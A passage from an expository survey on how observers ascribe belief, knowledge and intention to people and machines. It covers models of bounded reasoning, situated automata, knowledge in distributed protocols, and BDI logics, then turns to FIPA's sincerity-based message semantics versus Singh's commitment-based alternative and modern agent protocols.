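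An awareness set can describe almost any pattern of failures, but the describer has to know the pattern already. In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago pointed out that the beliefs obey a rule of inference only as far as the awareness set does, and asked why we should not define belief directly by whatever determines the set. This is a serious objection for a describer. He can't decide whether the second wise man's awareness set includes "my spot is white" without knowing whether the man would reach that conclusion, which is what he wanted to learn from the model.

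Awareness is easier to find out about when it means having heard of something. A describer may well know that Pat has never heard of the second safe, and can infer that she has no beliefs about its combination. But the wise men have all heard of all three spots, so if the awareness set contains every sentence about subjects the agent has heard of, they are as omniscient about the spots as before.

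Konolige's own remedy was to describe the reasoning step by step. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige 1984), later published as a book, develops the *deduction model*, in which an agent has a set of base beliefs and a set of inference rules, and believes whatever the rules can derive from the base. If the rules are complete, the model agrees with the possible-worlds analysis. But if the second wise man has no rule for reasoning about what the first would have said, he stays ignorant of his colour in WWB, and the third man can represent this.

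The model is better at representing a player who lacks a rule of inference than one who lacks time. Each step in a search of all chess games is trivial, so a player with rules for the individual steps will eventually derive the answer, which the model then includes among his beliefs. To prevent this, whoever describes the player must choose rules that stop applying after a certain number of steps, which requires knowing how many steps the player can manage.

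The describer must therefore supply a set of rules. If he has a program's design, he may be able to read the rules from it. With people, he has to infer them from successes and failures, as teachers do when they use a child's wrong answers to work out which rule of algebra the child is missing. This works reasonably well when the subject is narrow and there are many exercises, but a wise man's single "I don't know" before the king is much too little evidence.

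Jago reduced what has to be learned to something closer to a single number. He started with the sentences an agent assents to and what the agent has plainly seen, then added whatever the agent could infer in at most δ steps. The describer chooses the smallest δ that explains what the agent does. If a woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella, a small δ explains this without crediting her with a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. But a physicist may reason many steps ahead about quantum theory and hardly at all about footwear. Jago therefore restricted the inferences to relevant ones, so the describer also needs to know which sentences are relevant to which. δ also gives little basis for predicting what the agent will conclude about a new subject.

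### Using one's own mind as the model

Kaplan and Schubert had the observer simulate the other person's reasoning instead of describing it. In their model, every agent has a *belief machine* that accepts new sentences and answers questions about what the agent believes. They assumed that all agents have identical machines, so two people's beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. To find out whether Mary believes it will rain, an observer enters what he knows she believes into a fresh copy of his own machine and asks it whether it will rain. If it answers "yes", he ascribes the belief to her.

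They proved that this *simulation* never leads from true premises to a false conclusion if the machine meets three conditions:

- Hearing something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- It could have reached any set of beliefs it has by hearing finitely many sentences, without giving up any belief on the way.
- The order of those sentences makes no difference to the beliefs.

These conditions let the observer leave out some of what Mary has learned. If the clouds and the thunder are enough for the machine to answer "yes" about rain, Mary believes it will rain whatever else she has learned. But to conclude that she does not believe something, the observer needs all of her information, as he did when he was trying to prove ignorance with possible worlds. Kaplan and Schubert gave an example of a machine that can report on its own ignorance. An observer tells his copy only p,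 and it reports that it does not believe q. He concludes that Mary believes she does not believe q, but Mary has also been told q. This machine violates the second condition.

Simulation requires the observer to be like the other person. Its great advantage over the deduction model is that the observer can follow his own rules without being able to write them down. Kaplan and Schubert thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to assume that people are alike in this way. Philosophers who interpret unknown languages rely on a related assumption, the principle of charity. But the likeness fails in the case of the not-so-wise man. If the third man simulates the second with his own machine, he will get "yes" in WWB and wrongly conclude that his own spot is white. Kaplan and Schubert recommended that an observer treat the result of a simulation as a rule of thumb when the two reasoners are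 only similar.

They also used "believes" only for what a person can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people, for example, believe that 12 is not prime but have to work out whether 97 is. The wise men's puzzle takes work too, so on this definition even the third man believes nothing about his spot until he has thought it through. Kaplan and Schubert described another form of simulation, Andrew Haas's, which covers longer reasoning but requires the observer to know that the other person has begun to consider the question. In the puzzle, observers know this from the king's question, at least about the man he has just asked.

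People often guess what others believe without simulating any reasoning. ViewGen, a program that Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks developed to model the participants in a conversation, ascribes its own beliefs to everyone else unless it has contrary evidence. In an example from Lee and Wilks's *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, the program believes the world is round and so assumes that John does too. Goals and intentions vary more from person to person, so ViewGen ascribes those using stereotypes instead, such as that doctors want to cure their patients.

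Default ascription meets the availability requirement better than the other remedies, because the describer always has his own beliefs and looks for other people's only when the conversation requires them. Lee and Wilks reported that a study of recorded dialogues had found none that required more than two levels of nested belief. They also reported that speakers quickly corrected mistaken assumptions about what they shared.

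But the method gives the wrong result for the wise men. The third man sees that the first man's spot is white and by default ascribes this belief to him, so he concludes that the first man knows his own colour before anyone has spoken. According to Lee and Wilks, the contrary evidence that would block this ascription is normally an explicit belief that the other person believes the opposite. The first man does not believe that his spot is black, so there is no such evidence here. The third man would need a rule that people cannot see their own foreheads. Defaults work for the shape of the earth because almost everyone has had the chance to learn it. When people are known to have different information, the describer has to keep track of who could have learned what, as McCarthy did in his axioms.

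### When a bound is enough

Someone who finds every remedy too demanding can keep the perfect reasoner but use him only as a limit. Konolige accepted this use because he thought the original puzzle was a good test of what ideal agents could conclude. Jago likewise held that a person believes at most what follows from what they accept, and at least what they explicitly judge to be true.

Sometimes a description only needs to give an upper limit on what people can work out. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a published sample paper gives away any of the real answers. If a perfect reasoner could not work out the answers from the sample paper and everything else the students know, no student can. The examiner does not need to know how well any of them reasons, but he still needs a limit on their information, so the difficulty of proving ignorance remains.

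In other cases the limit is correct but useless. Many codes use a large public number whose prime factors reveal the secret key. A perfect reasoner would know the key at once, just as he would know the combination in the puzzle about 8,633. A describer who wants to know whether a bank account is safe therefore has to consider how much computation the reasoning takes.

The limit also applies more clearly to knowledge than to belief. Someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic believes something that does not follow from his other beliefs, and a perfect reasoner with the same information would not believe it. Jago's upper limit starts from the person's judgements, so it includes the wrong answer if the person has judged it to be right. But the describer then has to find out about the mistake before setting the limit.

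The third wise man learns the color of his own spot from the second man's failure to reach a conclusion. That failure is informative only if the second man would have reached one had the third man's spot been black. The third man therefore needs to know that the second reasons at least well enough to draw this one inference from the first man's "no". The second man need not be omniscient, and an upper limit on what he knows would not help the third. The third man could find out whether his colleague is capable of the inference by setting him a similar puzzle beforehand.

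## A robot whose design is fully known

The third wise man has to test his colleague because nobody can give him a plan of how that colleague reasons. An engineer has such a plan for a robot she designed. She knows every component and how each state follows from the one before, although she may not be able to read the robot's memory while it is working. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985), Stanley Rosenschein, then director of the AI centre at SRI International, asked what it means for such a machine to know something. The usual answer was that the machine stores a sentence expressing the fact, or can derive one from other stored sentences. His alternative, the *situated-automata* approach, examines how the machine's states correlate with the states of its environment. The engineer uses logic to analyse the machine, which need not contain any logic itself.

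### A circuit that knows the ground is wet

In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) say that a component x *carries the information* that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its current value. For example, if a warning light can be on only when the tank is nearly empty, then the light being on carries the information that the tank is nearly empty.

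Kaelbling and Rosenschein also designed a programming language, Ruler, whose compiler builds circuits on this principle. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), a page from a survey by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, reproduces an example of Kaelbling's. The programmer enters what the inputs mean ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), fixed facts (rain makes the ground wet), facts about change (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out) and what the output should mean (the ground is wet whenever the output bit is on). Ruler then constructs a circuit whose output has that meaning.

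A suitable circuit needs one more input, which is on whenever the sun is out, and a memory bit that starts off. At each step the memory bit turns on if the rain input is on. It stays on if it was already on and the sun input is off. Otherwise it is off. The engineer can prove that the ground is wet whenever the memory bit is on:

1. At the start the bit is off, so there is nothing to prove.
2. If the bit is on at a later step because the rain input is on, it is raining, and the ground is wet.
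3. If the bit is on because it was on a step earlier, the ground was wet then. The sun has not come out since, so the ground is still wet.

The bit therefore carries the information that the ground is wet, although the circuit contains no sentence about the ground. When the bit is off, it does not carry the information that the ground is dry, because someone may have switched the robot on just after a shower.

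A real robot has too many states to go through in this way, which was also an objection to the automaton model of 1969. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, dealt with this by treating each component as an agent and following the information from gate to gate. Suppose one wire is on only when p is true and another only when q is true. If both wires feed an AND gate, its output, when on, carries the information that p and q are both true. If they feed an OR gate, it carries only the information that at least one of them is true. The engineer can therefore prove facts about a large machine from facts about its parts, without listing the whole machine's states.

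### The same definition for networks of computers

Researchers on distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, arrived at nearly the same definition. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define a *run* as a complete history of one way the system could behave, and a *point* as a moment in a run. They treat a system as the set of its possible runs. An agent's *local state* is everything in its own memory. The agent knows p at a point when p is true at every point of the system where its local state is the same.

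This is the possible-worlds analysis with points as the worlds. Hintikka's relation R(w,v) now holds exactly when the agent's local state is the same at w and v. The robot's design determines which worlds are compatible with its knowledge, whereas in the example of Mary and the kitchen light those worlds had to be stipulated.

Halpern and Moses let the modeller base an agent's knowledge on something other than its local state. If the modeller uses everything the agent has ever sent and received, the agent never forgets. If the modeller uses the local state and two different histories lead to the same state, the agent no longer knows which of them occurred. This happens in Edward Moore's four-state machine when q1 and q3 both lead to q4.

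### Sending one bit over a bad line

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi illustrate the definition in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) with the *bit-transmission problem*. A sender has to communicate a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message but never alters one. The sender transmits the bit at every step until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until it gets the bit, then sends an acknowledgement at every step. The sender's local state consists of its bit and whether it has received an acknowledgement, and the receiver's consists of the bit it has received, if any.

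Suppose that the bit is 1:

1. Before any message arrives, the receiver's state is empty. It is also empty at points where the bit is 0, so the receiver does not know the bit.
2. When a copy of the bit arrives, the receiver's state becomes "1". It has this state only at points where the sender's bit is 1, so it now knows the bit. The sender's state is the same as it was before the copy arrived, so the sender does not know that the receiver knows.
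3. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender's state becomes "1, acknowledged". This happens only at points where the receiver has the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows it. The receiver's state is the same as it would be if every acknowledgement had gone astray. It therefore does not know that the sender knows this.

The sender can stop after the third step, but the receiver has to continue because it never finds out whether an acknowledgement got through. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, the receiver would know that it had arrived, but the sender would not know whether the receiver had learned this.

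For some tasks, no number of messages is enough. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will win only if they attack together and who communicate by a messenger the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. Suppose k + 1 were the fewest delivered messages with which any plan could succeed. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other must therefore attack even if it does not arrive, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. A plan with no messages also fails, because the second general never hears of the attack. The generals can therefore never attack, even if every message gets through.

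### What the engineer gains

Halpern and Moses observed that designers had always reasoned informally about what a processor "knows". A designer might say, for instance, that a processor can discard a packet of data once it knows the packet has arrived. Published proofs left this reasoning out, which made them harder to follow. The definition turns the designer's remark into a statement that can be true or false of a given protocol, and she can prove it.

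The proofs also reduce how much a technician has to observe. If she has read the sender's program and notices that the sender has stopped transmitting, she can conclude, without looking into either memory, that the receiver has the bit and that the sender knows this. For this kind of ascription, the availability requirement requires only the design and a little observed behaviour, which is much less than a list of every state.

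This is weaker support for McCarthy's claim that people need mental concepts to state what they know about machines. "The sender knows that the receiver has the bit" is by definition shorthand for a statement about which states can occur together. The technician could use the longer statement instead. It would only be less convenient, though considerably so with three or four levels of "knows that".

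### Which runs to include

A machine's design does not by itself determine what the machine knows. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the information in a signal depends on constraints on everything else in the system. The more the designer can rule out elsewhere, the more information a signal carries. The proof for the rain circuit assumes that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. If a dry wind can also dry the ground at night, the memory bit may be on when the ground is dry, so it no longer carries the information that the ground is wet, even though the wiring is unchanged.

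The bit-transmission problem is just as sensitive. If the model includes even one run in which noise turns a 0 into a 1, however unlikely, a receiver in state "1" does not know the bit. Conversely, if messages arrive at once or not at all, and the model excludes every run in which the line loses more than ten messages in a row, a sender that counts its transmissions knows after the eleventh that the receiver has the bit, before any acknowledgement comes back.

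Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, consider two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their environment. Alice does not know whether p is true. But she knows that if p is true, Bob is aware of this, and that if p is false, he is not. There seems to be a proof that she can never be in this position:

1. Suppose that p is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false.
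2. If Bob sent Alice the message "I don't know p", she could infer that p is false.
3. But two robots that know nothing about p cannot discover that it is false just by talking to each other. So p must be true.
4. Alice can go through this argument herself, so she knows that p is true after all.

Now let p be "the line between us is working", and suppose that Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob knows that the line works. Alice does not, but she knows that if it works, Bob knows it. She also knows that if it is broken, Bob cannot tell whether it is broken or she has not written. She is in the position that the proof ruled out. The proof fails because, if p were false, Bob's message in step 2 could not reach her. Fagin and colleagues show that the proof needs three assumptions: neither robot forgets anything, the facts in question do not affect communication, and the robots start from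 independent observations of their environment. If we drop any one of these assumptions, Alice can be in this position.

An engineer can often defend her choice of runs, since she may have tested the line and may know the climate. But two engineers with the same circuit diagram and different views about the weather will ascribe different knowledge to the robot, even if neither has made a logical error.

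The definition also ascribes knowledge to things that do nothing. Halpern and Moses note that a processor whose state never changes still knows every fact that is true at all points of the system. A brick lying in the robot's field would therefore know that rain makes the ground wet. McCarthy added economy to his criteria for belief so that a stone would have no beliefs, but this definition has no criterion that excludes such objects.

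### A machine that cannot be mistaken

The system's actual point is always one of the points where the agent has its current local state. Anything true at all of those points is therefore true at the actual one, so an agent never "knows" something false. Knowledge should have this property, but it leaves no room for error.

Suppose that a garden sprinkler wets the rain sensor on a dry day. If the engineer's system includes runs with sprinklers, the wet sensor carries only the information that it is raining or a sprinkler is on, so the robot has made no mistake. If she left sprinklers out, her model does not include what happened and her theorem does not apply. Either way, she cannot give the obvious explanation that the robot put its rain cover on because it thought it was raining. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to programs partly because doing so allows explanations of this kind.

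Halpern and Moses also define a looser notion that allows mistakes. It assigns each processor a set of sentences it "believes", and requires only that the set depend on the processor's history. This is very close to the 1969 belief predicate B(s,p) and has the same defect, since someone can assign the belief about Waterloo to a processor as easily as to a desk lamp.

Moses and Yoav Shoham proposed something in between in "Belief as Defeasible Knowledge" (1993). In the simplest version, an agent believes p, relative to an assumption, if it knows that the assumption implies p. The robot wrongly believes that it is raining, relative to the assumption that no sprinkler is on. The engineer can still prove from the design that it has this belief, but she has to choose the assumption. In this version, a robot that finds out the assumption is false then believes everything, relative to that assumption.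 Moses and Shoham gave further versions to deal with that.

### Consequences that nobody computes

The definition is a form of the possible-worlds analysis, so it keeps logical omniscience. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor that need not be aware of it or compute anything to get it. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge *external* because it is meant for the designer, and the machine cannot use it to answer questions.

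Seel (1991) argued in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems* that the problem comes from reading the rules of the logic as inferences the agent performs. Some fast-reacting machines manipulate no formulas, so they have no inferences to perform or fail to perform. This seems right for the rain circuit. If its memory bit carries the information that the ground is wet, it also carries the information that the ground is wet or the moon is made of cheese. This means only that the engineer may draw that conclusion.

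The difficulty returns when she uses knowledge to predict what a machine will do. Suppose a robot will open a door if it knows the factors of the number painted on it. Under the definition, the robot knows the factors as soon as its camera registers the number, but it may take a year to compute them and open the door. Halpern and Moses say that in such cases it is often crucial for the definition to account for how much a processor can compute. Negative results don't have this problem, because if the generals could not coordinate an attack even with unlimited reasoning power, they cannot do so with less.

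### Logics of belief, desire and intention

By 2000 there were many logics of what an agent believes, wants and intends, but it was often unclear how they related to actual programs. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, called such a theory *computationally grounded* if it has an interpretation in terms of some concrete model of computation. He considered this essential for any claim that a theory expresses properties of real systems. In a possible-worlds logic, it means that the worlds, and the relations between them, must correspond to states that a program can be in. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, described in *Wooldridge*, another page of the 1994 survey, he had already built logics of belief on the histories that a system produces as it runs.

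The local-state definition of knowledge meets the demand, and a definition of goals can meet it too. Kaelbling and Rosenschein posit one fixed top-level goal, which they call Nirvana, and count p as a goal of component x if x carries the information that p implies Nirvana. This definition is crude. As they observe, it always makes the impossible a goal, since the impossible implies everything. And if eating the sandwich in the drawer would bring Nirvana, then so would eating it and smashing the drawer, so that is a goal too. These extra goals do no harm in a tool for designers, who only write down the goals they care about, but the definition is very different from what people mean when they say that someone wants a sandwich.

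In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to capture more of the ordinary notion of intention. Their logic gives an agent two relations between worlds, one for what it believes and one for what it has chosen. The chosen worlds are among those compatible with its beliefs. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if it believes p is false now, has chosen that p be true later, and will not give up this goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. They defined intention as a persistent goal of a certain kind. In "Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture" (1991; *BDI* stands for belief, desire and intention), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff used worlds in which time branches into several possible futures. They gave the agent three relations, for beliefs, goals and intentions, and treated intention as basic.

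Neither logic is grounded in the sense of 2000. The theorist starts with the relations as part of the mathematical structure, and the axioms restrict their general form, for instance by excluding contradictory beliefs. But neither logic has a rule for determining, from a program and one of its states, which worlds the program believes possible or has chosen. Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor to room 5. One theorist says it intends the parcel to be in room 5, and another says it intends to be in room 5 itself with the parcel. Both have read the whole program, and both can define relations that satisfy every axiom. They may find reasons to prefer one account, such as what the robot does when someone offers to take the parcel, but the logic does not supply these reasons.

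Defenders of these logics reply that they were meant for describing or specifying agents, not as languages for agents to reason in, and Cohen and Levesque presented theirs this way. A specification can be useful before anyone knows how to build the thing specified. With Cohen and Levesque's logic, a designer can state precisely that a robot should neither drop its goals at the first distraction nor pursue them once they are hopeless. Rao and Georgeff described in "BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice" (1995) how the ideas had guided working software, including an air-traffic management system on trial at Sydney airport. They admitted that the programs greatly simplified the theory. A program might store only beliefs about the present state of the world, for example, and represent an intention as a stack of partly completed plans.

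This is a good defence of using the logics to think about design, but a weaker one of using them to describe a finished machine, because anyone checking the machine against its specification still has to decide which of its states count as beliefs. In programs of the kind Rao and Georgeff described, the programmer has made that decision by setting aside one part of memory for beliefs and another for intentions. Such a program can hold false beliefs and miss consequences of its true ones, which the local-state definition does not allow, but its beliefs are then whatever the programmer has labelled as beliefs. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott had warned AI researchers against taking the name of a data structure as evidence of what it does. A list called BELIEFS that the robot never consults when it acts would fail McCarthy's criteria, and an engineer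 with the full design is well placed to check whether the robot consults it.

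## A messaging standard that required sincere belief

An engineer who has a robot's design can check whether the robot consults its list of beliefs. A company whose purchasing program deals with another company's sales program usually can't make that check, because it has only the messages. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, nevertheless began to define messages between such programs by what the sender believes and intends.

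FIPA wanted each message label to mean the same thing in every program, to avoid the problems of an earlier language, KQML. KQML had labels such as "tell" and "reply", but research groups used them differently, and their programs could not interpret one another's messages. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) identifies the lack of a formal meaning for these labels as one thing that held KQML back.

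### The conditions on "inform"

The version that FIPA (2002) adopted as a standard defines 22 kinds of message. The most basic is *inform*. Agent i may inform agent j of p only if this formula is true:

Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)

Bᵢp means that i believes p. Bifⱼp means that j either believes p or believes that p is false. Uifⱼp means that j is unsure whether p is true but thinks one answer more likely. The sender must therefore believe the content, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender does not have to find out what the receiver thinks.

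FIPA also gave each message a *rational effect*, the result an agent would send it to achieve. The rational effect of an inform message is that the receiver believes p. Under the standard, an agent that intends to send a message also intends its rational effect, so the sender of an inform message must intend the receiver to believe p. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes p, but whether the receiver believes p too depends on how much it trusts the sender.

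Under McCarthy's criteria, a machine's assertions counted as expressing its beliefs unless it had a goal that involved lying. FIPA dropped this exception and required agents to believe what they asserted. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but left these cases outside the standard.

Two related messages cover receivers who already have a view. An agent *confirms* p if it believes that the receiver leans towards p, and *disconfirms* p if it believes that the receiver wrongly believes p or leans towards it. FIPA chose the conditions so that no two of the three messages would ever fit the same case, but sometimes none of them fits. Suppose a plum seller knows that the buyer has inspected the plums and formed a view on whether they are ripe, but does not know which view. The seller cannot inform the buyer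 that they are ripe, because the buyer already has a view, and it cannot confirm or disconfirm anything without first asking what that view is.

FIPA based its belief operator on the possible-worlds analysis, which makes its agents logically omniscient. If the seller believes that the buyer believes there are 50 boxes of 40 plums each, then it also believes that the buyer believes there are 2,000 plums. The second condition therefore forbids the seller from informing the buyer of the total, even if the buyer's program cannot multiply.

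### Fifty boxes of plums

FIPA illustrated several messages with a sale of 50 boxes of plums. The version below adds a statement about how fresh they are.

| Message | Content | What must be true of the sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for proposals, from the buyer | The seller should offer 50 boxes at a price below $10 | It has no view on what price the seller would agree to, and does not believe that the seller already intends to tell it |
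| Inform, from the seller | The plums were picked this week | It believes this, and does not believe that the buyer has a view on it |
| Propose, from the seller | 50 boxes for $5 | It believes that it will intend the sale if the buyer does, and does not believe that the buyer has a view on this |
| Accept proposal, from the buyer | The sale at $5 | It intends the seller to sell at $5, and does not believe that the seller has a view on whether it intends this |

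The last column contains only beliefs and intentions because FIPA defined proposing and accepting as special cases of informing. The buyer's acceptance reports an intention, and FIPA also defined a *cancel* message for reporting that one no longer has such an intention. Under the formulas, the buyer does not owe anyone $5.

Suppose the two companies fall out and an arbitrator obtains a complete and genuine log of the messages. She can check that each message has the right form, that $5 is below $10, and that the acceptance refers to the proposal, but she cannot check the last column. If the plums are a month old, the seller may have relied on a wrong label. If they are fresh, the seller may still have made the claim without any information about them. Repeating the statement would not prove a violation either, because the seller may have thought that the buyer did not believe it the first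 time.

The log alone proves a violation only if no sender could have met the condition. For example, FIPA's logic rules out contradictory beliefs, so no agent can properly inform another that the plums are both ripe and not ripe. Nor can an agent properly inform another of a logical truth, because every agent is assumed to believe it already. Neither message is likely to come up in a practical dispute.

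Reading the programs might not settle the matter, because FIPA allowed goals and intentions to be explicit entries in a program's memory or implicit in its "call stack and programming assumptions". It required agents that claimed conformance to behave according to the definitions, but acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether they did.

### Two critics in 1998

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, criticised the draft standard in "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles" (1998). He argued that a standard is useless if nobody can determine who complies with it, because people need to know which program is at fault when an interaction breaks down. He asked how anyone could tell whether a program believes that it is raining. If the program must have the entry "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", most practical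 programs have no beliefs, and even two programs with identical entries may act so differently that it is unclear whether they believe the same things. If no such entry is required, a designer can claim any beliefs for the program and make it compliant by saying so in its documentation.

Singh cited McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* in discussing the intentional stance, which he found compelling, but he said the stance does not show how to determine the unique beliefs of an arbitrary agent from its design and environment. McCarthy had not promised a unique answer. The user of a time-sharing system can manage without one, because if his first guess about the system's beliefs is wrong, he can try another. An arbitrator has a harder task because a seller accused of lying can defend itself by claiming any other beliefs that fit the evidence equally well.

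Singh also thought that the sincerity condition made such a language unsuitable for negotiation and electronic commerce, where nobody can assume sincerity. The 2002 formulas do allow ordinary haggling, since a seller may sincerely offer the plums for $5 while being ready to accept $4. But a seller that invents a rival buyer violates the condition on inform, and the real buyer cannot prove it. The condition on the receiver's view also prevents an agent from using inform to confirm an agreed price. In Singh's example, an agent closes a negotiation by saying, "Okay, so the price is $5," but it believes that the other side already accepts this.

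In the same year Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, called for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether a program conforms. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained why FIPA's definitions did not allow this. A condition on the sender is a specification, so checking it should be an ordinary problem of program verification, but nobody understood how to attribute mental states like FIPA's to programs, so there was nothing definite to verify. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* repeats the point and defines messages only for programs written in AgentSpeak. These programs store their beliefs in a dedicated part of memory, which determines what a seller written in AgentSpeak believes, but not what a seller written in Java believes.

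Wooldridge kept the mental vocabulary but used the local-state definition of knowledge to ground it in the states of programs. In his language, the sender of an inform message must *know* the content, and he drops the condition on the receiver's view. His example is a program that sets a variable x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x is 7. It then counts upwards and makes the announcement when x reaches 7. Under this definition, a program always knows the values of its own variables, so an observer can prove that this one conforms.

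The rule is harder to apply to statements about plums than to statements about variables. Knowledge in this sense is never false, so a seller that sincerely trusts a wrong label breaks the rule. If the model allows labels to be wrong, a seller that relies only on a correct label breaks it too. The observer also needs access to the programs, which rival companies may be unwilling to share.

### Meaning as a public commitment

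Singh's alternative was to define a message by the commitments it creates. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) explains the idea with a football match. When the referee says "foul", it is a foul and the state of the game changes, but a player saying it has no such effect. Singh's own example was an auction, where a bidder is liable for the price even if he never intended to pay. Singh's reason, repeated in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, was that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of autonomous programs with different designs.

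A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, something the debtor must make true, and often a condition. The sale of the plums now goes like this:

1. The call for proposals commits the buyer to nothing. If the rules of the market oblige sellers to answer such calls, the seller now owes the buyer a reply.
2. By stating that the plums were picked this week, the seller commits itself to the truth of that statement.
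3. By making its proposal, the seller commits itself to deliver 50 boxes by Friday if the buyer accepts by noon.
4. The buyer accepts at eleven. The condition is met, so the seller owes the plums, and the buyer owes $5 on delivery.

Without the deadlines, a seller that had not delivered could always say that it still might, and the arbitrator could never establish a breach.

She can now work out who owes what from the log and the market's rules, and check records of delivery and payment to see whether each side kept its commitments. If the plums are a month old, the seller has broken a commitment, whether it lied or made an honest mistake. The log does not record their age, but she can have someone inspect them. In this respect, commitments satisfy the availability requirement much better than FIPA's conditions do.

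Public rules can also partly replace the need for sincerity. One of Singh's examples was a rule that a seller must quote every buyer the same price within a given period. An arbitrator with all the logs can check this, but a buyer with only its own log cannot. Singh allowed agents to cancel their commitments, subject to further commitments that prevent arbitrary behaviour. According to *G2CP* (2026), Yolum and Singh later developed commitment-based protocols that let agents handle exceptions flexibly, and Fornara and Colombetti formalised how commitments begin and end. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches prefer such public definitions to ones based on beliefs and intentions.

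A defender of FIPA's definitions can object that commitments leave out why an agent speaks. They record that the seller is answerable for its claim about freshness, but not that it made the claim to justify its price. FIPA meant its rational effects to help agents plan, and gave the example of Harry, who asks Sally whether it is raining because he wants to have a barbecue. If Sally guesses his purpose, she can add that rain is due in the evening, which a list of commitments would give her no reason to mention.

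Singh replied that beliefs and intentions belong in the design of individual agents rather than in the standard. Harry's designer can give him goals, and Sally's designer can have her guess at them, as long as both agents behave in public as the rules require. This is a good answer on compliance, because Sally can be helpful without any guarantee that her guess is right. But agents still need to describe minds. A buyer choosing between two sellers with identical commitments will want to know which one really intends to deliver, so it has to ascribe intentions on partial evidence. The buyer may be wrong, but its mistake does not determine who is liable.

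### From FIPA to the protocols of 2025 and 2026

In practice, programmers could use FIPA's labels without its logic. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a Java platform for building agents to FIPA's standards, did not explicitly account for the messages' meaning. The add-on supplied some of the missing checks. For example, it refused to send an inform message whose content was an action instead of a proposition, a mistake an arbitrator could have caught from the log. *Coral Protocol* (2025) reports that developers of agents built on large language models have not widely adopted KQML or FIPA's language and often prefer simple data formats or natural language.

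Two newer protocols have become common for such agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), agents using either protocol describe their capabilities in structured text that a language model interprets, whereas FIPA's language relied on definitions in modal logic. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) lists the main parts of A2A as a message format, "Agent Cards" and a fixed set of stages through which a task passes, none of which is a mental state. Both papers are secondary sources, so they are weaker evidence of what the protocols omit than the specifications themselves would be.

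Writers disagree about how much meaning the new protocols fix. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) holds that MCP and A2A standardise only a message's envelope, not the meaning of its contents. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), which compares 18 protocols, counts A2A among the few with relatively explicit support for clarifying messages, aligning context or verifying what agents have understood. Even full support for all three would not meet FIPA's requirement of sincere belief, because two agents can agree on what "picked this week" means while one is lying.

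If the plum traders used A2A, the seller might write in ordinary English that it "can do fifty boxes for $5". Version 1.0 of the protocol introduced signed Agent Cards to guard against impersonation, which would help the arbitrator establish which agent had made the offer. She could also see whether the seller had marked the task as completed. But she would have to decide from the wording whether the sentence was a promise or an estimate. *G2CP* describes this as a tradeoff of natural language, which gives agents flexibility but makes their messages less precise and harder to verify.

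## A bettor whose beliefs are measured by choices

FIPA's language could express that an agent leaned towards p, but not how strongly. A numerical probability would express the strength exactly. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every sentence of their formalism. They agreed that programs would eventually have to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to giving every sentence a probability. It was unclear which numbers would match people's confidence in sentences containing "all" or "some". People also usually lack the information to assign the numbers, so a formalism that needs them fails the availability requirement.

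If a colleague says it will probably rain, a listener using a formalism that accepts only numbers must enter a number such as 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. He has no reason to prefer any of these.

The classic way to put a number on a belief is to infer it from choices. If Mary would rather win a dollar if it rains than if a coin lands heads, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Her choices among other bets can narrow down the probability she gives to rain, even if she has never thought of a number.

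### Ramsey's coin and Savage's theorem

A choice depends on what a person wants as well as on what she believes. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the difficulty as one of untangling the two contributions. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to do it in "Truth and Probability" (1926):

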